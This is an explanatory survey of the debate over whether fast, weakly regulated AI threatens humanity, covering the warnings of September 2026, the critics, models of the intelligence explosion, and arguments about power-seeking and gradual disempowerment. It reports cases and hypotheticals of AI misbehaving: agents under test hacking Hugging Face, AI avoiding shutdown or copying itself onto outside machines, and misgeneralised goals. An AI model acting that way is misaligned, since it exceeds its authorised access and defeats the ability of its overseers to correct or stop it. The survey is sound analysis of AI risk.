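# Fast AI and cyber growth under weak regulation as a threat to humanity: the case, the critics and the evidence

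## The claim that fast, weakly regulated AI endangers humanity

Many AI researchers, company executives and public officials argue that AI and digital attack tools are improving faster than the defences and laws that should contain them, and that this could end in catastrophe for humanity. The worry is decades older than today's systems. It became front-page news in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), a colleague put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and the company's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Others with comparable credentials think the claim is mistaken or, in a few cases, silly.

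### Terms

People in this debate often misunderstand each other because they have harms of very different sizes in mind. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Studies often set the threshold at about a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, though this varies. An engineered virus that killed three million people would meet the first threshold, and an internet collapse that cost 300 billion dollars would meet the second even if it killed nobody.

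Existential risk, a subset of this, is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanent would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. Extinction risk is narrower still, covering only the chance that every human dies. A pandemic that killed 99% of people would not be extinction if the rest lived to rebuild.

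The claim concerns general-purpose AI, in which a single model can do many kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, writing a computer program and explaining a chemistry paper. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers train these models rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network until its outputs fit the examples. The inner workings of the resulting model remain poorly understood, so developers have to test it to learn what it will do. However, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk.

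An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out many steps on its own. For example, an agent given a report of a software bug opens the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

Such systems can lead to mass harm in two main ways. One is misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with the help of AI, as when a criminal has a model write a program that locks a hospital's computers for ransom. Misuse can be hard to recognise. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Anthropic blocked a request for Claude's help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, while acknowledging that such research can also lead to better vaccines.

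Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them, and nobody can readily stop or correct them. For example, an agent told to keep a service running might copy itself onto outside machines faster than its owners can find the copies. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and they judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for it. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it predates the incidents that prompted the 2026 warnings.

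### The argument in five premises

Those who give the warning rarely lay it out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. AI and cyber capability is growing very fast, perhaps exponentially, which would mean that it doubles in a constant time. The evidence here is trend measurement: researchers set successive models comparable tasks and plot the results against the calendar.
2. This growth reaches abilities that could cause mass harm, through misuse or loss of control. Controlled tests of hacking and biology bear on this, as do reports of agents acting outside their instructions and records of real attacks. For abilities that no system has yet, there is only theory and modelling.
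3. Defences and institutions improve more slowly. This compares two rates, so a steep rise in attacking skill settles nothing by itself. Attack records help, if they show how fast defenders repair flaws as well as how fast attackers exploit them.
4. Existing rules are too weak to close the gap. The legal record bears on this: what statutes require, whom they cover, and whether anyone enforces them.
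5. The chance of catastrophe is therefore unacceptably high. Expert surveys, forecasts and risk models supply the estimates.

Much of this argument appears in essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By contrast, Amodei says, AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

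Each step in the argument can fail separately. Growth could stall before it produces the dangerous abilities, or those abilities could help defenders as much as attackers, a question that Bengio and colleagues leave open for cyberattacks. Someone could also accept the first four premises and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand, because the gap between threats and defences could be small. "Unacceptably" is a value judgement, which no measurement can settle. Slowing down also has drawbacks, which Amodei has to weigh because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

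The evidence is also much stronger for some steps than for others. Bengio and colleagues write that some risks, including harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, have robust empirical support, while the case for risks from future abilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

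### From Good to the Statement on AI Risk

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the basic idea behind the argument in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, and most of the later literature is about that condition.

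In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known illustration of the danger. In it, a very capable AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories. The AI has no malice towards people, who are simply in the way. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the idea at length and brought it to general readers. Its title is now the usual word for AI that far surpasses the best human minds.

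On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. In its single sentence, the signatories asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence format. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign. The statement is good evidence that leading people in the field shared the worry, but it does very little to establish any particular premise behind it.

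Critics objected immediately. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru criticised warnings about AI's power from people who had invested billions in building it. Other sceptics pointed out that companies profit when the public overestimates their products, and wanted scientists to work on known harms first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

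### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. The case that drew the most attention was in July, when OpenAI models under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first big stage of building a model. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted posts in which Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

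Coxon's resignation shows what an insider expects but does not document a safety breach. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any company stock vested, which counts against a financial motive for talking up the technology. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but was concerned that companies under pressure to race would later "have to cut corners".

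Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied to the resignation the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that the estimate was personal and not the company's, and that Hubinger rated the risk from the models available at the time as low.

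In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to putting a number on the risk of extinction from AI. Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one, yet the public hears "10%" as an expert measurement when it comes from someone whose job title suggests expertise. The objection to the precision seems right, but it doesn't show that the danger is any smaller, since the missing track record equally undermines an estimate of 0%.

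In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for AI development to slow down, for two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, an early form of Good's loop, which is now called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would pass the usual financial threshold for a catastrophe but fall far short of the extinction that Coxon and Hubinger discussed. Some experts whom Gulf News consulted find even the botnet far-fetched, because the internet is too divided for anything to seize all of it.

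Amodei asks for a slower pace and explicitly not for a halt. His plan has three steps: give outside evaluators employee-like access inside each company, set common limits among companies in democratic countries, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when open letters first proposed one, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He thinks researchers can learn more from current models, so an extra year or two would be worth having.

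Das (2026) reported in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* that rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed, at least with the direction. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators as well. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das that people who think they can control the speed of development are "just deluding themselves." One could share his doubt about the remedy and still accept every premise about the danger.

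### What the critics deny

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Yann LeCun, his former chief AI scientist, both reject the talk of doom, but for incompatible reasons. Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the present approach to AI will not even reach human level.

LeCun disputes the early steps of the argument. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports his view that larger language models will never add up to human-level intelligence, and that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence alone. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports his view of the Hugging Face affair, which is that the agents did exactly what their operators had asked, inside a badly designed sandbox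 (a closed test environment) that leaked. Amodei describes the same agents as attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Incident reports can help settle this factual disagreement. CBS News quotes a counterargument to LeCun's point about human-level intelligence from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist: to become very dangerous, an AI need only surpass enough human abilities, not all of them.

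In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, Zuckerberg locates the danger in concentrated power and proposes giving superintelligence to everyone. Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, reports that he concedes risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and AI that escapes human control. But Zuckerberg denies that defence must fall behind, arguing that many competing systems would hold one another in check. On the day of the essay, Meta released an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and change. However, a wide release also arms attackers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

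Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputes the last two premises. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he argues that existing American law on product liability and unauthorised entry is sufficient, and puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. Hubinger's ten per cent covers the decade to 2036, so a reader could accept Huang's figure and still accept most of Hubinger's.

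The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that new AI abilities do not have large effects as quickly as laboratories develop them, because people and organisations adopt technology slowly. Both worked on the report by Bengio and colleagues, Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, denies that there is a credible path from present systems to the end of humanity. He told Gulf News that the arguments are "sci-fi" and that they help the laboratories recruit. Coxon partly concedes the first point, writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The objection is stronger against claims about loss of control than against claims about misuse, for which the scenarios are fairly specific. Researchers at the RAND Corporation,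 for instance, have outlined an attack with a new pathogen in which people, rather than an autonomous AI, plan the attack and spread the pathogen.

Both sides face suspicion about their motives. Nvidia sells the chips, Meta gives away models, and LeCun's new company is building an alternative to language models. An opinion column in the Financial Express reports the opposite charge from venture capitalists, who say the market leaders want a slowdown to preserve their lead. President Trump called the fears a hoax. On 18 September a lawsuit in California accused the leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, on the ground that paying subscribers would get less for their money.

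## Arguments from theory, and the replies to them

Readers can judge the theoretical case for danger from AI without knowing who profits from it, because a commercial motive does not make an argument unsound. The four main arguments are that AI could speed up its own development, that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, that attackers could gain more from AI than defenders, and that people could gradually hand control to AI systems without any system seizing it.

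### Growth that feeds on itself

Economists usually write the feedback behind Good's intelligence explosion as

dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is how fast it rises, c sets the overall pace, and the exponent p describes how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 1 per year. If p = 0, capability has no effect on the pace, and A reaches 2 after one year. If p = 0.5, A reaches 2.25 in that time. If p = 1, growth is exponential and A reaches 2.72. If p = 2, A reaches 2 after six months and 10 in less than eleven months, and it grows without limit as the end of the year approaches.

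Any p above 1 eventually leads to the same kind of runaway growth. If p is 1.1, A is only 2.87 after a year, which would be hard to tell from exponential growth in real data, but it still goes to infinity after ten years. Hardly anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the infinity means the equation must stop describing reality at some earlier date. Before then, it might still hold over an enormous rise in capability.

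If AI does all the research on AI, p might exceed 1, because each doubling of its efficiency lets a fixed stock of computers do the work of twice as many automated researchers. Duplication reduces this benefit, since researchers working at the same time repeat some of each other's work. So does the growing difficulty of finding ideas once people have found the easy ones. In a model that Ord takes from recent economics, p equals 1 + λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and shrinks with duplication, and β grows with the difficulty of finding ideas. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β, and nobody knows either number precisely.

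Even the amount of duplication is disputed. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author defend the possibility of an explosion. In the paper's online discussion, the co-author imagined copying one excellent engineer many times. The copies could retrain and specialise, whereas a company that hires people soon runs out of excellent candidates. A commenter replied that a company of copies would be a "groupthink factory" because every copy would have the same blind spots.

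In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad expects the growing difficulty of finding ideas to outweigh the gains from AI improving itself. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because companies added enough money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Bottlenecks also limit growth, because a process gets at most ten times faster if engineers can't speed up a tenth of it. Steep growth often flattens out, as world population growth did after a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad doesn't rule out an explosion, but he concludes that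 its defenders need to give far stronger evidence than they have.

The equation already includes part of this objection, since β represents diminishing returns. These prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the growth in automated research. Drug research can't show whether they will, because better drugs don't produce more researchers.

Another of Thorstad's arguments depends on how performance is measured. He cites work in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But Ord points out that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their underlying strength, which is defined by the odds of winning, so the same gains are exponential when measured by strength. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, which makes it hard to say which description is right, so both sides should be less confident.

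Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes them in a model of AI research with fixed numbers of computers and human researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Tadepalli drops the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, finding it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Without that assumption, an intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to rise fast enough. Progress is limited by the tasks that still need people if only efficiency rises, and if only capability rises, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

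Tadepalli asks whether doubling all past research effort would more than double capability, and asks the same about efficiency. A return above 1 means that it would. Recent data give a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49% of simulated draws. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the speed of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Explosions happened in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

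Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case in which extra researchers, human or automated, can't make up for a shortage of computing. Better software alone could then cause an explosion only if returns were so high that a constant number of human researchers could set one off without help from AI, which seems unlikely.

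Ord points out that the standard equation leaves out the time each round of feedback takes. In each round, a company trains a model, which then helps to build its successor. If a round always takes at least some minimum time, only so many rounds fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. A true runaway would require the rounds to keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If machines took over the work of making computers faster, the first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the present method of printing chips could take decades. Ord thinks it very unlikely that such times can approach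 zero. He finds it more plausible that growth speeds up while AI takes over research from people, then settles into a faster exponential and finally levels off.

This rules out infinite growth, but dangerously fast growth is still possible. *rebooting the singularity* argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that a short burst of safety-relevant change is credible. The growth argument probably can't support more than that, but even a tenfold speed-up could leave testers far behind.

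### Why an AI might seek power

Fast growth doesn't by itself explain why the resulting systems would turn against anyone. The usual explanation goes back to two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro on the "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would have unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for almost every final goal. The sand-counting machine can't count if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival.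 It has similar reasons to keep its goal unchanged and to acquire resources.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a thing can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes a great deal of time and will probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. To see how much of Bostrom's thesis holds, Gallow supposes that a superintelligence has desires picked at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices they tend to favour. Gallow finds three slight biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival,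 self-improvement or resources. Even the bias towards keeping desires is disputed. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses more on how strongly AI systems would want power. The warning follows only if they are likely to want it so much that they'd accept the ruin of humanity to get it. Most people want money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. People have many goals at once and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about nation-states, which seek power without necessarily wiping out their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in those rival states.

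Some researchers have tried to prove a form of the thesis mathematically. The best-known theorems are by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a much simplified version, an agent can either shut down and stay in one state forever, or carry on and be able to reach any of three other states. If the four states are assigned values at random, shutdown has the highest value only a quarter of the time, so most such agents avoid it.

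Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which designers replace the shutdown state with a large "Dreamland", which agents can enter but never leave, and where they do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same method of counting implies that most agents will go there. If counting states is a good guide to behaviour, then, the problem has an easy fix, but if it isn't, the theorems give little reason to expect real systems to resist shutdown. This seems a serious problem for the theorems, though not for the less formal worry behind them.

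Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends that worry. He concedes that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants, so instrumental convergence predicts very little. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because such power would let the agent bring about almost any outcome. The comparison with ordinary people may therefore not hold in the cases that matter most, since one reason people don't try to take over the world is that they know they would fail.

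Thorstad would reply that most people don't want to rule the world, which moves the dispute to what goals AI systems learn. Training can instil the wrong ones. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a far worse case, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a chat answer shows only that a model understands the objection, not that it would act on it when it had a task to finish. Observed misbehaviour by AI agents is better evidence of how they would act than Russell's scenario or GPT-4o's refusal.

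### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to quantify this argument is a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith set out six premises about the period up to 2070, estimated the probability of each assuming all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own | 65% | 65% |
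| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised it to above 10%. Small changes to the inputs make a large difference. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering them by ten gives a little under 2%. Treating the first two premises as certain, which is more plausible after five years of rapid progress, gives just under 10%. Someone persuaded by Thorstad and Gallow might put the third and fourth premises at 5% each, which gives about one chance in 2,000.

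Some critics, more worried than Carlsmith was, think that the method itself produces numbers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has passed five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed and should have a much better than even chance at the sixth, and people find it hard to adjust for this. Similarly, if misaligned systems are already seeking power in damaging ways, control has probably turned out to be difficult, and the 40% for the next premise should take that into account.

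There is also more than one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers power-seeking by misaligned systems and leaves out, for example, a dictator who uses obedient ones. If a separate route had a 3% chance, the two together would come to about 8%. This is a good reason not to read 5% as the total risk from AI, but it doesn't show that 5% is too low for the route Carlsmith was estimating. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so any error must be in the probabilities being multiplied, and those could be too high as well as too low.

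### Attack and defence

With misuse, people supply the bad intentions, so nobody has to show that an AI would develop its own. The risk depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders of software have some reason to worry. An attacker needs only one flaw that is still open, while a defender has to find it, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine, including those nobody has maintained for years. AI can make flaws easier for both sides to find, but it does less to speed up repairs at a hospital that can't take its scanners out of service until the weekend. Publishing a repair can even help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

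Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave an influential reason for more optimism in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argued that in several kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability q. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × q × (1 − q) on average. That is 9 flaws when both sides make little effort and q is 0.1, 25 when q is 0.5, 9 again when q is 0.9, and about one when q is 0.99.

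One flaw may be enough for attackers, though. At 0.99 there is still a 63% chance that they have at least one they can use, and this falls to about 10% only at 0.999. The calculation also favours defenders, because it assumes that they repair everything they find immediately and that nobody writes new code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe may well be right about where the balance ends up, but a great deal of damage could happen before then. Reaching that point could take even longer in biology, because a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people.

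LeCun also expects defenders to catch up. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including LeCun. On the podcast, he argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and that personal AI assistants will stop manipulative AI much as spam filters stop junk mail. In another episode, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks lasting control of superintelligence is impossible, pointed out that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. His objection is fair, because LeCun's historical examples all come from attacks that people could learn from afterwards, but it doesn't weaken LeCun's view of ordinary cyberattacks, which people can often recover from.

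### Harm without a takeover

Humanity might also lose control without any attack or rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including David Krueger of the Statement on AI Risk, observe that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on income tax has to keep its population healthy, educated and fairly content, while one that depends on oil has less reason to. If AI did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from the owners of AI systems, and machines could replace many of the police and soldiers whose refusal to obey has sometimes brought down a government.

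This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to one that let AI make them faster, and a government that held back might fall behind its rivals. The losses of influence would also reinforce each other, because people who no longer matter to the economy have less political power to demand their influence back. Humanity might eventually be unable to change its own future, which would count as an existential catastrophe.

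The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" existential risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption each do limited damage but together weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different process, in which institutions may keep working very well but no longer serve people. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a category of systemic risks that covers both. They stress that such risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly, so aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not be enough.

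One objection is that people keep their political rights when they stop working. Pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments treat them with great care because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, and that many of those workers are pensioners' children and expect to retire themselves. It is unclear whether voters would still influence governments once hardly anyone's work mattered, because no modern state has been in that position. Oil states are the nearest comparison, but they vary. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich on oil, but it was already a democracy before it found any.

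### AI as normal technology

The gradual argument requires people to give AI a large share of economic and political decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this will take much longer than the warnings suggest. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they reject treating AI as a separate species. The word "normal" caused confusion, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

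Their main step is to separate inventing AI methods from making useful products and from adopting those products. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to change the layout of the building and the organisation of the work as well as replace the steam engine. A hospital that adopts AI for diagnosis likewise has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes, however capable the model is.

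This gives Narayanan and Kapoor a reply to Bostrom's paper clip factory. They argue that a machine that took its instructions so literally would botch small jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of large ones. They would place many of the defences against misuse outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, it often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but email filters and web browsers can still catch the fraud when it arrives.

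The reply about paper clips works best if failures show up early, while the stakes are low, and less well if a system behaves properly until it has something to gain from misbehaving. The argument from slow adoption applies to hospitals, but not to criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or have to retrain thousands of staff. AI companies are also among the fastest users of their own products, and the feedback loop in the growth argument could run almost entirely inside them.

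*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) partly answers this last point. The essay announces a non-profit research organisation called STABL and places its outlook on a chart. One axis measures how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously and neglect the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who assume that keeping society safe means slowing down the models. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and they find that few others do.

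Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. Some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics answer that faster drug discovery won't help much because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the sceptics should go on to ask how to make them faster. They take a similar approach to the risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on aligning every model or on keeping models from people who would misuse them. They would put more effort into resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence.

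Kapoor and colleagues therefore accept the warning's first premise, rapid growth, and much of its third, slow institutions. They disagree with Amodei about what slow institutions imply. Amodei thinks slow governments leave people exposed. Kapoor and colleagues think the slowness of organisations in general slows AI's effects, and that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. Both could be right about different dangers, since slow organisations may delay AI's effects on the economy but hardly hinder attackers.

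Kapoor and colleagues also take self-improvement seriously and have begun testing for it. They object that most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to verify, which are the tasks at which AI has improved fastest. In their first open-ended trials, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already run its own research, but it applies only to the agents tested, and the group plans to repeat the trials regularly with better ones.

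### Whether evidence could refute the claims

Critics sometimes call predictions of extinction unfalsifiable, because nobody will be left to check the forecast if the disaster happens, and believers can say it is merely late if it doesn't. This is true of some versions of the claim. Yampolskiy's view that nobody can guarantee safety for ever is compatible with any number of safe years. Ord shows that, except with the simplest equation, nobody can tell from a finite record of growth whether a process would eventually run to infinity. The belief that countermeasures will always emerge also has this weakness, because only a disaster could refute it.

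Forecasts with a date are only slightly better, because waiting to see whether they come true is a very slow way to settle the argument. Someone who gives equal weight to Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% should, if the decade passes safely, still give Hubinger's estimate a weight of 47%, down from 50%.

Testing the premises makes more sense, and some evidence suggests that the dispute depends on claims that can be tested. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into premises and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current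 state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable, but they differ on how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample of experts, but the finding fits the arguments above, which rarely depend on values.

The warnings would be less convincing if efficiency progress turned out to be as slow as in the bottom fifth of Tadepalli's simulations, or if the time between generations of models stopped falling. They would also be less convincing if more capable systems accepted shutdown more often than weaker ones, even when it kept them from finishing their task, or if defenders started closing flaws faster than attackers found them. The opposite findings should worry the critics. Kapoor and colleagues would also have less reason to expect a slow transition if AI agents began to produce research that expert reviewers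 accepted. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the four arguments to test because there is no agreed measure of human influence. The share of national income that goes to wages would be a start, though that share also changes for many other reasons.

Even good answers to these questions would not give an observed rate of catastrophe, because nobody can count how many civilisations have built superintelligence and survived. Tadepalli's 49% is a share of simulated draws, and Carlsmith's 5% comes from multiplying one person's probability judgements. Theory can show that a catastrophe is possible under stated assumptions and identify the quantities on which the danger depends. Researchers have put the most effort into measuring one of these, the growth of AI capability.

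## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially

Most test scores can't show whether AI capability doubles in a constant time, because they stop at 100%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, instead measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail at it. On that measure, the best models have improved roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. The main doubts are how well the tests represent other work and how long the growth will last.

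### How researchers measure a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The model is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

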